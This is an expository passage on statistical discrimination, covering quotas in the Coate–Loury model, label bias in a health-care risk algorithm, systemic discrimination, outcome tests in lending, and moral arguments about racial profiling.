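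Coate and Loury instead study a quota that requires employers to promote the same share of each group. Suppose that in the example A makes up 90 percent of the workforce. Employers promote 87.5 percent of A and must now promote the same share of B. Because A is larger, it costs them less to promote more of B than to turn away people in A. If they promote everyone in B who passes or gets an unclear result, they reach only 65 percent of B, so they must also promote 64 percent of those who fail.

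An untrained member of B now has an 82 percent chance of promotion. Training makes promotion certain, but the increase is worth only about $2,700, so the trained share falls from 30 to 27 percent. Employers then have to promote even more members of B who failed. The process settles with 25 percent of B trained and employers promoting two-thirds of the members who fail. Coate and Loury call this a "patronizing" equilibrium. The promotion rates are equal, but employers correctly believe that fewer members of B are trained than before the quota. If the regulator lifts the quota, employers go back to turning away members of B whose results are unclear.

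The outcome reverses if the better job is worth an extra $9,000 instead of $15,000. Without a quota, 45 percent of A and 18 percent of B train. With the quota, employers at first need to promote only a third of the members of B who fail. Training is then worth about $3,000 to members of B, more than before the quota, and 30 percent of them train. As more members of B train, employers promote fewer who failed, and the trained share rises to 35, 38 and 40 percent, and eventually to 45. Once the share passes 38.5 percent, employers would promote members of B with unclear results even without the quota, so the regulator can lift it.

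Coate and Loury prove that a quota must remove the difference in beliefs if a stricter cutoff always reduces the share of a group that gets promoted, even after allowing for its effect on training. Equal promotion rates then require equal cutoffs, which lead to equal training. As a rough guide, the condition holds if the test reveals little about who has trained, or if the average worker would find training a poor investment even with the strongest incentive any cutoff can provide. In the example, training costs $5,000 on average, and the strongest incentive is $7,500 in the first case and $4,500 in the second.

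When the condition fails, a stricter cutoff can sometimes lead to more promotions, because so many more people train. Patronizing equilibria are then possible for some payoffs, provided the group the quota is meant to help is small enough. Even a quota that makes beliefs about the two groups equal may do harm, because it could equalize them by moving both groups to the low equilibrium.

Coate and Loury prefer to pay members of the disadvantaged group a bonus when they get the better job, because this makes training more valuable at any given cutoff. Paying employers to promote them lowers the cutoff and can backfire in the same way as a quota. But if employers promote nobody from the group, its members won't expect to receive the bonus, so it won't motivate them to train, and a quota may be the only way to start promotions.

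People may respond better to quotas than the model predicts. In *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action*, Carlin, Kidd and Pot (2007) easily produced the good outcome in the laboratory but not the patronizing one. Participants invested more than the theory predicted, which the researchers attribute to the appeal of certainty. In the example above, training turns an 83 percent chance into a certainty, and people may invest more to get that certainty than it is worth on average. One laboratory game can't settle how people respond in real careers, but it is a reason not to treat the patronizing outcome as the normal result of a quota.

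### When an algorithm makes the decisions

An algorithm could replace the employers in the example without changing the result. A predictor built from B's records would give anyone in B with an unclear result a 41 percent chance of having trained, and it would reject them all. Rebuilding it every year from new records wouldn't help, because the new workers would have faced the same cutoff when they decided whether to train.

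Algorithms can also create a gap between groups whose skills are fixed. Baek and Makhdoumi, in *The Feedback Loop of Statistical Discrimination*, extend Phelps's model by assuming that a firm judges a group more accurately the more of its members it has recently hired. When the hiring cutoff is high, a noisy signal leads to few hires, which make the next round's signal noisier. Each group ends up with either a steady positive hiring rate or no hires at all, depending on whether its initial noise is below a threshold. If two groups with the same skills start on opposite sides of that threshold, the firm will keep hiring from one and stop hiring from the other. Smaller groups need a clearer initial signal because they give the firm fewer hires to learn from. Baek and Makhdoumi found the same two outcomes when they simulated a firm that fits a predictor to its own hiring data.

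Quotas work better in this model than in Coate and Loury's. If a good state exists for a group, raising its hiring rate to that of a group already in the good state is always enough to move it there. Hiring more people improves the firm's information, and in the basic model it can't weaken anyone's reason to train. The quota must be large enough to push the noise below the threshold, so a large quota can work quickly where a small one fails even if it lasts for years.

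The effect of discrimination also depends on what the firm learns about the people it hires. Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici (2023) find that a little discrimination early in a career grows into a large gap in lifetime earnings in jobs where employers mainly notice failures, but corrects itself in jobs where they mainly notice successes.

These employers all take people's behaviour as given. *Classification in Equilibrium* (Penn and Patty, 2025) studies a designer who announces a rule in advance and knows how people will respond to it. Penn and Patty prove that a designer who wants only accuracy may do best by rewarding people with low scores, because people are easier to classify when nearly all of them behave alike. In the training example, if an employer announced that it would promote nobody, nobody would train, so every rejection would be correct. Some people in Penn and Patty's model would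 do the desired thing even without a reward, and rewarding low scores discourages them too.

The same goal of accuracy can therefore lead a designer to encourage good behaviour in one group and discourage it in another. Penn and Patty show that some other objectives prevent this, such as requiring that a minimum share of the people rewarded did the desired thing. An employer that cared about profit would also avoid a rule of promoting no one, since it earns nothing by correctly turning people away. For a fixed population, minimising mistakes and maximising profit can lead to the same cutoff, but they lead to different ones once the rule changes how people behave.

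Gaps can also appear when the selection is fair. *Strategic Costs of Perceived Bias in Fair Selection* (Celis, Huang and colleagues, 2025) models an institution that measures merit perfectly and treats everybody alike, but one group expects to gain less from being selected and so makes less effort. For example, if members of A expected the better job to be worth $12,000 instead of $15,000, 60 percent of them would train instead of 75 percent, with the same cutoff.

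*Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (Pokharel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) models two groups that start out identical. A college admits the best-qualified people first, and attending it makes people more likely to be well qualified in the next generation. Luck alone opens gaps between the groups, especially when the groups are small, and these gaps later close. But if belonging to the leading group gives people even a slight extra advantage, such as better contacts, a gap that began by chance becomes permanent.

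### How much inequality does this explain?

These models show that accurate beliefs can sustain differences between otherwise identical groups. They don't show how often this happens, and Lang and Lehmann judge that models of self-confirming stereotypes have little empirical content so far.

One problem is that the models can fit almost any pattern of careers. If employers set a stricter cutoff for Black workers in the first job, those who clear it may be especially capable and later win promotion more easily. Roland Fryer showed that this can happen in a version of Coate and Loury's model. But Jee-Yeon Lehmann found that Black lawyers were more likely than comparable white lawyers to get the most prestigious entry-level jobs at law firms and less likely to win promotion afterwards. A different version of the theory can explain that pattern too.

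Researchers also don't know what to hold constant when they compare workers. If scores on the Armed Forces Qualifying Test stand for the cost of training, the model doesn't predict that Black and white workers with high scores will earn similar amounts, though they do. If the scores stand for training itself, the model predicts that they affect Black workers' pay less than white workers', but Lang and Lehmann say the data don't show this.

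Lang and Lehmann's deeper objection is to the assumption that the groups enter the labour market as equals. Black and white Americans grow up with different schools, neighbourhoods and family resources, and these differences can change their incentives to train. In one of their examples, a good test result adds about 3.1 to a worker's pay in a group where 80 percent have trained, and 4.7 in a group where only 20 percent have, because a good result does more to set a worker apart in the second group. A low opinion of the group then gives some of its members more reason to train. Lang and Lehmann compare this with the saying that Black people have to work twice as hard to get ahead.

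Surveys find the beliefs that the models assume. Among 179 Chicago employers interviewed in 1988, 74 percent expressed negative views of inner-city Black men, as did 12 of the 15 Black employers. Dislike of another race is unlikely to explain the views of those 12. But the survey can't show whether employers' expectations caused any of the differences they described.

Experiments can show cause and effect, though only on a small scale. Fryer, Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt gave "purple" workers in a classroom game higher training costs for ten rounds, then made costs equal for the next fifty. Purple workers still trained less, and employers still hired fewer of them. *Collective Reputation and the Dynamics of Statistical Discrimination* (Kim and Loury, 2018) similarly argues that a bad equilibrium is more stable than the original models suggest, because a group with a poor reputation can't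 escape it simply by expecting better treatment.

Lang and Lehmann complain that most experimental tests leave out the two-way dependence between workers and employers that produces several equilibria. Ordinary hiring records are also limited, because they show only how people respond to the cutoffs employers actually used. Coate and Loury suggest that a single employer whose own workers decide whether to invest in skills could learn more by trying different promotion standards. If the employer lowered the standard for B and more members of B then trained, it would know that the old standard had been discouraging them from training.

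## Is the prediction really accurate, and about what?

The models so far mostly describe decision-makers whose beliefs about groups are accurate. In real data, an outsider sees only a gap between groups, which can have several causes. Suppose a lender charges borrowers in group B more interest than borrowers in group A. Borrowers in B may default more often than borrowers in A with similar application files, or the lender may wrongly believe that they do. The lender may have records of something other than default, such as accounts sent to debt collectors, and its staff may send B's accounts sooner. Or employers may pay B less for the same work, so B's files show lower incomes and the lender charges more for that reason.

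If B really defaults more often, or if low pay makes loans harder to repay, the lender's prices follow risk. If the lender is mistaken about B or is predicting the wrong thing, it may sincerely believe its prices follow risk when they don't. Several of these causes can operate at once, and establishing each one takes a different kind of evidence.

### Mistaken beliefs

Take again the employer who pays people their predicted skill, giving weight $\gamma$ to a test score and the rest to the group mean. Let $\mu_A$ be group A's mean, which the employer knows, and $m_B$ what the employer believes B's mean to be. Let $d$ be the amount the employer deducts from B's pay out of dislike. Then two people with the same score, one from each group, differ in pay by

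$$D=(1-\gamma)(\mu_A-m_B)+d$$

Suppose both groups average 50, $\gamma$ is one half, and a researcher finds a pay gap of 2.5 points. An employer who dislikes neither group but wrongly believes B averages 45 would produce that gap. So would an employer with correct beliefs who deducts 2.5 points out of dislike, or one who believes B averages 48 and deducts 1.5 out of dislike.

*Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2025) studies this identification problem, in which several explanations fit the data equally well. An earlier version uses the term "isodiscrimination curve" for the combinations of preferences and beliefs that produce the same amount of discrimination. In the example, the curve is a straight line, and pay data alone can't show where on it an employer falls.

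Researchers who overlook mistaken beliefs tend to overestimate prejudice. They calculate how much of the gap correct beliefs would explain and attribute the rest to dislike. Here correct beliefs explain none of the gap, so they would attribute all 2.5 points to prejudice even if the employer had none. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues demonstrate this misclassification in theory and in an experiment.

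Researchers can also make the opposite mistake by assuming that employers' statistics are accurate. If the gap shrinks when employers learn more about each applicant, beliefs probably caused part of it. But this doesn't show that the beliefs were accurate, because better information raises $\gamma$, which shrinks the first term of the formula whether or not $m_B$ is correct. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues reviewed the empirical economics literature from 1990 to 2018 and found that most papers tried to separate taste-based from statistical discrimination, but fewer than 7 percent considered inaccurate beliefs. Much of the evidence for statistical discrimination therefore doesn't show whether the statistics were right.

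The direct way to check accuracy is to ask decision-makers what they believe and compare their answers with the facts. The sports-card dealers John List studied did well on such a check, but other people do worse. *Misperception and Informativeness in Statistical Discrimination* (Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that users of the question-and-answer site StackExchange misjudge the abilities of women and men, and that some employers and bail judges misjudge racial differences in crime.

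Wage histories offer an indirect check. Altonji and Pierret, in *Employer Learning and Statistical Discrimination*, reasoned that employers first judge young workers by what they can see, such as years of schooling, and later by how productive the workers turn out to be. As workers gain experience, their pay should then depend less on schooling and more on abilities that employers could not see at first. Data on young American men supported this account but did not fit the hypothesis that firms make full use of the information in race, perhaps partly because of anti-discrimination law. Evidence that employers use schooling accurately therefore does not show that they use race accurately.

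The distinction matters in practice because accurate information can change a mistaken belief. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues found that inaccurate statistical discrimination decreased when they gave people the correct figures. An employer who was already right about the groups, or who disliked one of them, would have no such reason to change.

More information about individuals is a less reliable remedy. Suppose half of each group is qualified for a better job, but employers, who are right about A, think only a fifth of B is. They promote people whose chance of being qualified they put above 60 percent, so without a test they promote nobody. Then they introduce a weak test, on which a good result only doubles the odds that someone is qualified. A good result raises their estimate to 67 percent for a member of A and to 33 percent for a member of B, so they promote only from A. With a perfect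 test, their beliefs about the groups wouldn't matter. Escudé and colleagues prove that extra information narrows pay gaps between equally skilled groups only under stringent conditions, because it also changes which jobs people get.

### When the records measure something else

A predictor fitted to enough records would correct a wrong belief about B's average, provided that the records show the true outcome. Often they show a measured outcome instead. Write $Y$ for the true outcome, $Y'$ for the measured one and $u$ for the error, so that $Y'=Y+u$. The most accurate predictor of the measured outcome is then

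$$\mathbb{E}[Y'\mid X,G]=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X,G]+\mathbb{E}[u\mid X,G]$$

If the error is pure luck, it averages zero for everyone and the predictions are still right about $Y$. But suppose a firm trains a predictor on supervisors' ratings, and supervisors rate members of B 5 points too low whatever their skill. The last term is then $-5$ for everyone in B, and collecting more ratings only makes the predictor's estimate of that penalty more precise.

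An employer can detect bias in a test by comparing scores with people's later productivity, and can then correct for it. But if the productivity records are themselves biased, the employer's data contain nothing to check them against.

Leaving out group membership doesn't remove the error either. A group-blind predictor applies the average error among people with the same inputs. If 80 percent of the people with certain inputs belong to B, it lowers the scores of everyone with those inputs by 4 points, including the members of A.

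The usual check on a predictor can't reveal the problem. Suppose that the predictor is perfectly calibrated for the measured outcome, so that people with a score of $r$ have an average rating of $r$ in both groups. Their average true outcome is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid r,G]=r-\mathbb{E}[u\mid r,G]$$

Members of B are therefore 5 points better than members of A with the same score, but an auditor who compares scores with ratings finds nothing wrong.

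### Health costs and health needs

The best-known real case comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial tool that health systems used to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which offers extra appointments and attention from dedicated nurses. By industry estimates, tools of this type covered about 200 million people in the United States each year.

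The researchers obtained the tool's inputs, its scores and the patients' later health records from a large academic hospital. Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured primary-care patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put patients above the 97th percentile of scores forward for the programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

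The tool used the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. It predicted total medical spending in the following year, and did so well for both Black and white patients. At the median score, spending was $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. Among the top 5 percent of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059.

The results were very different for health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Counts of diagnoses may miss illness in people who see doctors less often, but the researchers also had laboratory results and blood-pressure readings. These showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

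The explanation is an error correlated with group, as in the algebra. Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year than that of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had less specialist care and inpatient surgery, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that equally ill and insured people might receive different amounts of care for reasons including difficulties with transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and how doctors treat Black patients. In one experiment they cite, Black patients randomly assigned to Black doctors took up more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to other doctors.

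To measure the disparity, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those automatically put forward from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The simulation used patients' actual health, which nobody knows in advance, so 46.5 percent is not a forecast of what a better predictor would achieve.

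A separate experiment gives a more realistic estimate. The researchers trained three new predictors in the same way, again without race, changing only the outcome each one predicted. They then looked at the patients each predictor scored at or above the 97th percentile. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Outcome predicted | Share of all costs in top group | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic conditions | Black share of top group |
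|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each predictor does best on the outcome it learned to predict, but the differences in performance are modest and much smaller than the differences in who gets help. A hospital comparing these predictors on accuracy alone could easily treat the choice of outcome as a technical detail.

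Doctors corrected little of the disparity. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those enrolled, and would have made up 18.3 percent if the hospital had chosen at random among people with similar scores. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for 3,695,943 patients and confirmed the problem. Black patients in those data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers used the same inputs and training process but trained the tool to predict a combination of health and cost instead, the excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758.

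Predicting cost was an ordinary choice, because the programme aimed partly to save money and the Society of Actuaries had judged the ten most widely used tools by how well they predicted cost. The number of chronic conditions is not quite the right outcome either, because a hospital wants to enrol the people whom the programme would help most. Health systems assume that these are the people with the greatest needs, but the sickest patients may not always gain the most, so a tool that predicts illness perfectly could still choose the wrong people.

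### When more inputs make things worse

Hansen's result that an extra input never makes the best prediction worse holds only for the outcome the predictor learns. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, work out what happens to the true outcome. Let $\hat Y_X$ be the best predictor of the measured outcome from the inputs $X$, and $\hat Y_{XZ}$ the best one that also uses $Z$. Adding $Z$ changes the squared error about the true outcome by

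$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat Y_{XZ}-\hat Y_X)^2\big]-2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(\hat Y_{XZ},Y\mid X)\big]$$

The covariance is positive if, among people with the same $X$, those with higher new predictions tend to have higher true outcomes. If the measured outcome is the true outcome, the second term is twice the first and the error falls. If the covariance is zero or negative, the error rises whenever the new input changes any predictions.

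This can easily happen in health care. Suppose two patients each cost $5,000 last year, but one lives beside the hospital and the other lives two hours away. The distant patient was probably sicker, since it takes more illness to run up the same bill when each visit requires a long journey. Next year the distant patient will probably cost less than the nearby one, because some of last year's illness will pass but the journey will be just as long. Adding distance to the inputs then improves the prediction of cost but lowers the score of the patient with the greater need. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues apply the same reasoning to predictions that use neighbourhood as an input and arrests as a measure of crime.

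To decide whether to add an input, the builder therefore has to judge how it relates to an outcome they usually can't observe. They can learn from the data that distance helps predict cost, but without some record of health they can't tell whether adding distance makes predictions of need more or less accurate.

### Earlier discrimination in the inputs

A decision-maker can have correct beliefs about the right outcome and still pass on discrimination that happened elsewhere. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, the company required a high-school diploma for transfers between jobs. It treated Black and white workers with the same schooling alike, but discrimination in education had left fewer Black workers with diplomas, and the diploma had no bearing on whether a worker could do the jobs.

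Economists usually test for discrimination by comparing people who look the same on paper. In an audit study, for instance, they send employers matching applications under names that suggest different races. Such a study would have found no discrimination at Duke Power. *Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2025) proposes a broader measure, total discrimination, which is the difference in treatment between equally qualified people from different groups. Part of this difference is direct, meaning it comes from group membership itself, with everything else on the application held fixed. The rest is systemic and comes from differences in what the applications contain.

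Take two groups of workers who would do a job equally well. In group A 80 percent have diplomas, and in group B 50 percent do. An employer promotes 60 percent of A's workers with diplomas, 50 percent of B's workers with diplomas, and 10 percent of everyone without one. In total it promotes 50 percent of A and 30 percent of B. If B's workers had A's diplomas but the employer still treated them as members of B, it would promote 42 percent of them. The gap of 20 points therefore divides as follows:

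$$\underbrace{50-30}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{(50-42)}_{\text{direct}}+\underbrace{(42-30)}_{\text{systemic}}$$

An audit study that gave both groups A's diplomas would measure the 8 points and miss the other 12. If the employer treated both groups the same and promoted 60 percent of everyone with a diploma, B's promotion rate would rise only to 35 percent. The size of the direct part also depends on whose diplomas the researcher holds fixed. With B's, it is 5 points rather than 8.

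Bohren, Hull and Imas distinguish two sources of the systemic part. Sometimes the groups are equally productive but the evidence about them differs, as with the diplomas. In their opening example, a nurse has some discretion in recording a patient's history, and a physician uses the file to decide whether to recommend cancer screening. If the nurse's notes are less complete for one group, a physician who reads every file the same way could still miss more of that group's cancers. Discrimination can also change productivity itself, for instance by keeping people out of jobs where they would have learned a skill.

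Researchers must therefore decide in what respect people are equally qualified, which they can't determine from the data. Suppose an employer correctly predicts that someone who never got a first job will be less productive in a second. The employer may not discriminate at all among people with the same current productivity, but it does treat people who started out with the same abilities differently.

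An experiment in the 2023 draft of the paper shows how large the systemic part can be. An earlier audit study by the sociologist Devah Pager had found that Black applicants for entry-level jobs were less likely to get through the application process than equally qualified white applicants. Bohren, Hull and Imas used those success rates to construct work histories for résumés, then asked real hiring managers how likely they would be to hire each applicant. One set of résumés had distinctively white names and the amount of experience white applicants would have gained. Another had distinctively Black names and the same amount of experience. A third had distinctively Black names and the smaller amount Black applicants would have gained.

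Managers rated the third set about 20 percent of a standard deviation below the first. The second set scored slightly below the first, but the difference was not statistically significant. So nearly all the discrimination in the ratings came from the missing experience. The researchers had told the managers about Pager's findings and how the gap in experience arose, but the managers still penalized the gap.

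The draft also describes a laboratory experiment in which researchers randomly assigned workers to two groups and gave "recommenders" a performance signal that was too high for one group and too low for the other. "Evaluators" saw only the recommenders' assessments. In one version, everyone knew about the bias, could have corrected for it, and earned more for accurate predictions. Recommenders removed some of the bias, and evaluators made no statistically significant correction for the rest. Aigner and Cain's assumption that employers will undo a known bias is reasonable for an ideal statistician, but these participants fell well short of that standard.

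Bohren, Hull and Imas report two field experiments in the published paper. In one, they show how racial discrimination can build up over several rounds of hiring. Employers discriminate more against applicants without experience, and experience is valuable later, so an early rejection has lasting effects. In the other, they show how gender differences in the language of recommendation letters can lead to unequal hiring in science and engineering.

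Studying a single decision is still useful. *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (Gaebler, Cai and colleagues, 2020) shows that researchers can estimate whether prosecutors treat Black and white people differently using only records of people the police arrested, even if the police discriminated. The researchers need to know about every factor that affects prosecutors' decisions and differs between the groups. The estimate covers the discrimination prosecutors added, but leaves out any harm the police had already done.

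### Comparing the people who were selected

Comparing people with identical inputs will never show direct discrimination by an algorithm that does not use race. Outcome tests, proposed by Gary Becker, instead compare what happens after the decision. If a bank holds group B to a stricter standard than group A, borrowers from B should default less often than borrowers from A. An auditor can compare their default rates without knowing what the bank knew about them.

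Default rates can differ between groups held to the same standard, because the standard sets the highest risk a bank will accept, while the default rate is an average over everyone it accepts. Suppose a bank knows each applicant's risk of default and lends to everyone below 10 percent. Half of group A has a risk of 2 percent and half has 8 percent. Half of group B has a risk of 6 percent and half has 9 percent. The bank lends to all of them, and 5 percent of A's borrowers and 7.5 percent of B's default. An auditor might conclude from these rates that the bank was lenient towards B, although both groups faced the same cutoff.

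Suppose the bank discriminates against B by lending to its members only if their risk is below 7 percent. It turns away half of B, including people whose risk is below the limit it sets for A. The default rate among B's borrowers falls to 6 percent, which is higher than A's 5 percent, so by this test the bank still appears to favour B.

Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality, because the average includes people who are well inside the cutoff. The two groups selected with the noisy test differed in average skill for the same reason. Comparing people close to the cutoff avoids the problem, as Obermeyer and colleagues did when they adjusted who was selected so that the marginal patients were equally ill. But an auditor often doesn't know who was close to the cutoff.

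Loan pricing offers another solution. If lenders compete, care only about average returns and charge each borrower according to risk, every loan should have the same expected profit. The average borrower and the marginal borrower are then equally profitable, so if one group's loans earn more than another's, the more profitable group has probably paid too much for its risk.

### An audit of a lending algorithm

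In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) applied this profit test to an American online lending platform. They had data on 79,251 three-year personal loans from 2019, including the applicant information the lender used to estimate risk. The platform decided approvals and prices automatically, without using race or sex. Lenders aren't allowed to collect this information for such loans, so the platform estimated the probability of each race from applicants' surnames and addresses, and of each sex from their first names.

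The researchers measured profit by the annual rate of return at which the repayments were worth as much as the original loan. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7 percent, while those to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers returned between 8.3 and 8.8 percent. Loans to men returned 8.3 percent and loans to women 9.1 percent. Relative to their risk, Black borrowers and men therefore received better terms than other borrowers.

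Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers (13.4 percent compared with 10.7 percent), and the higher interest they paid (an average of 20.2 percent compared with 19.4 percent) did not fully make up for the extra losses. Looking only at interest rates would have given the opposite impression about race.

A lender that dislikes risk would want higher profits from riskier groups, which could make differences in profit misleading. This lender did set higher target returns for riskier loans, but its targets for Black borrowers and men were among the highest, so risk aversion would raise its profit from these groups, not lower it. Black borrowers and men might also have been better at shopping around and accepted only good offers. To test this, the researchers used 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023 to estimate what would have happened if everybody had taken the loan they first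 asked for, and found the same gaps.

The most likely cause was miscalibration. The lender would not share its own risk scores, so Coots and colleagues trained a model on the same inputs, again without race or sex. It predicted too few defaults for Black borrowers and slightly too many for women, while its predictions for men and for the other large racial groups were about right. The interest rates the lender actually charged fit this explanation, since at any given rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women defaulted less often than men.

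Adding each borrower's estimated race and sex to the model corrected its predictions for every group but hardly changed overall accuracy. Accuracy, measured as the chance that the model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter, rose from 66.5 to 66.7 percent. A lender watching only that figure would have little reason to notice that its model misjudged some groups. The corrected model would lower approval rates by about 3 percentage points for Black applicants and raise them by about 1.5 points for women, but US lending law forbids lenders from using it.

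The profit test can detect discrimination in pricing but not in approval. If a lender turned away minority applicants at random and charged the rest fairly, its loans to minority borrowers would be as profitable as its loans to anyone else. Guessing race from names and addresses may also make the gaps look smaller than they are. Coots and colleagues studied only one lender, but they expect similar results elsewhere because other studies have found that credit scores underestimate risk for Black borrowers and overestimate it for women.

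The test also compares borrowers who are equally likely to repay, as US courts do when judging whether a difference in loan terms is justified. It therefore counts a higher price as fair even if someone is a riskier borrower because an employer underpaid them. If it instead compared people who would have been equally likely to repay without labour-market discrimination, the same loans could count as too expensive for Black borrowers.

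## Is it wrong to act on accurate group statistics?

Suppose an auditor finds that the decision-maker's beliefs are correct, the records measure the right outcome, and dislike of a group played no part in the decisions. Many people would still object to some of the decisions. In a 2004 Gallup poll, 67 percent of Americans said that police may never treat race as a predictor of crime when deciding which motorists to stop.

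Mogensen's *Racial Profiling and Cumulative Injustice* asks whether this objection holds when the statistics are true. He borrows the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's idea of "unalloyed" profiling, in which unprejudiced police use accurate, well-supported statistics and acceptable tactics to enforce justified laws, and reduce crime by doing so. Real profiling often falls short of this. Arrest figures may partly reflect earlier profiling, and officers may be abusive. The case is still useful because it removes the easy objections while leaving the surrounding society as unjust as the real one.

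In an invented example, a highway carries 80,000 white drivers and 20,000 Black drivers. One percent of the white drivers and 2 percent of the Black drivers are drug couriers. The police have time for 10,000 stops and can see nothing relevant about a driver except race.

| | Random stops | Only Black drivers stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Couriers caught | 120 | 200 |
| Innocent white drivers stopped | 7,920 | 0 |
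| Innocent Black drivers stopped | 1,960 | 9,800 |
| Chance of a stop for an innocent Black driver | 10% | 50% |

Profiling catches 80 more couriers and stops 80 fewer innocent people. A police force that cared only about making fewer mistakes would choose profiling, so anyone who objects has to appeal to something other than accuracy.

### Can anyone avoid generalising?

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer defended generalisation in his 2003 book *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes*. Harvard Magazine's *Profiling, Good and Bad* gives the example of pit bulls, which were 1 percent of American dogs but caused 20 of 28 recorded deaths from dog bites. Almost no pit bull kills anyone, but the breed is still informative about the risk. Insurers reason the same way about drivers, and Schauer notes that most people accept this.

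A common reply is that people should be judged as individuals, but this can't mean using no statistics, because that would leave nothing to judge them by. Schauer, quoted in lecture slides from Data Responsibly, argues that even seemingly direct observation "involves a process of inference and generalization". The interviewer's rating of an applicant in the training example is useful only because 80 percent of applicants with high ratings stay. Similarly, an officer who stops a driver for looking nervous relies on what nervous drivers have done before.

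Schauer didn't conclude that every accurate generalisation is acceptable. *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* (Eidelson, 2021) quotes his view that bans on sex discrimination are a "mandated underuse" of generalisations about sex, which compensates for people's tendency to exaggerate and overuse them. That is a good reason to restrict human judges, but a much weaker one in the highway example, which assumes that nobody exaggerates, or for a computer program that gives sex exactly the weight the data support.

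Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, agrees that the demand doesn't rule out generalisation. He takes it to require respect for people's autonomy, their capacity to shape their lives through their own choices. Decision-makers show this respect by giving reasonable weight to whatever evidence they have about a person's own choices, and by not treating the person's future choices as if group membership had already determined them.

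On this account, a firm wrongs a woman if it predicts from her sex that she will leave and ignores the ten years she spent in her last job. The highway police have no such evidence to ignore, so their guess isn't disrespectful merely because it uses race. In *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, Eidelson argues that racial inferences need not be disrespectful and that respect can even require them. His case against racial profiling therefore rests on its consequences.

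### Harm and insult

In Lippert-Rasmussen's (2020) own account, the wrongness of discrimination depends on three basic factors: how much people's welfare suffers, whether the losses fall on those who are already worse off, and what people deserve. Innocent drivers of one race deserve to be stopped no more than innocent drivers of the other, so whether the highway stops are wrong depends mostly on the first two factors.

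If a stop costs every innocent driver the same and all losses count equally, profiling wins. Now suppose that Black drivers are worse off to begin with and that a loss to one of them counts double. Moving from random stops to profiling then adds $2\times7{,}840-7{,}920=7{,}760$ units of harm, where one unit is a stop of an innocent white driver. Each of the 80 extra couriers caught would have to be worth at least 97 such stops. The factor of two is arbitrary, but it shows how much depends on a number that the crime statistics can't supply. (The economist Maximilian Kasy contrasts adding up welfare in this way with asking whether a rule is fair to people of equal merit.)

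It is also unrealistic to assume that every stop does the same amount of harm. Mogensen describes Elmo Randolph, a Black man whom New Jersey state troopers stopped more than 50 times between 1991 and 2000 on his way to and from work, without ever giving him a ticket. The legal scholar Randall Kennedy argues that profiling feeds resentment of the police, which makes it harder for the police and courts to do their jobs. But most crime occurs within racial groups, so Black residents might gain most if profiling did reduce it. On a harm-based account, whether the stops are permissible depends on whether the gains are large enough to justify the harm.

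Deborah Hellman, also a legal scholar, argues that whether a practice is wrong depends on what it expresses. Given the history of race in America, she thinks openly profiling Black drivers suggests, beyond any statistic, that "blacks are naturally disposed to be criminals". On her account, the highway stops are wrong because they demean Black drivers, while a profile of white suspects carries no comparable message. This explains why people react so differently to similar inferences. Few people saw any serious injustice when profiles described the unknown Beltway sniper as white during the 2002 hunt, and many accept that young men pay more for car insurance.

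Both accounts run into trouble if the police keep the profile secret. The US government, for example, never released most details of the profile that airports began using in the 1990s to screen for terrorists, though it did say that race was not included. If nobody knows about a profile, it is hard to see how it sends a message, and it should cause less resentment. The stops themselves would still be frightening and humiliating. But Mogensen points out that a new law on signalling could also lead police to stop more Black drivers, say because fewer of them had practice with such a law, and few people would object to it in the same way.

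Eidelson accepts the implication. Mogensen quotes him as saying that secret profiling might face "no substantial moral objection" in some imaginary, entirely harmless case, though Eidelson doesn't think there is a persuasive real-world argument for it. The philosopher David Boonin observes that almost everyone who opposes racial profiling thinks it would be wrong even if it stayed secret. If they are right, harm and insult can't be the only things that make it wrong.

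### Small wrongs in a large pattern

Mogensen thinks they are not. He proposes that it is unfair, other things equal, to treat one person worse than another when three conditions hold:

- The decision-maker relies on a judgement about what the person merits, and bases it on some trait.
- The person isn't responsible for having the trait.
- The person isn't responsible for the fact that the decision-maker uses the trait in this way.

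On this view, people have an interest in controlling how others judge them. The highway stops meet all three conditions, whether or not anyone knows about the profile. Searching for a South Asian mugger because the victim described one does not meet all three, because if the suspect is the mugger, he is responsible for the police looking for a South Asian man. Casting only Black actors in a Black role doesn't meet the first condition, because the director isn't judging anyone's merit.

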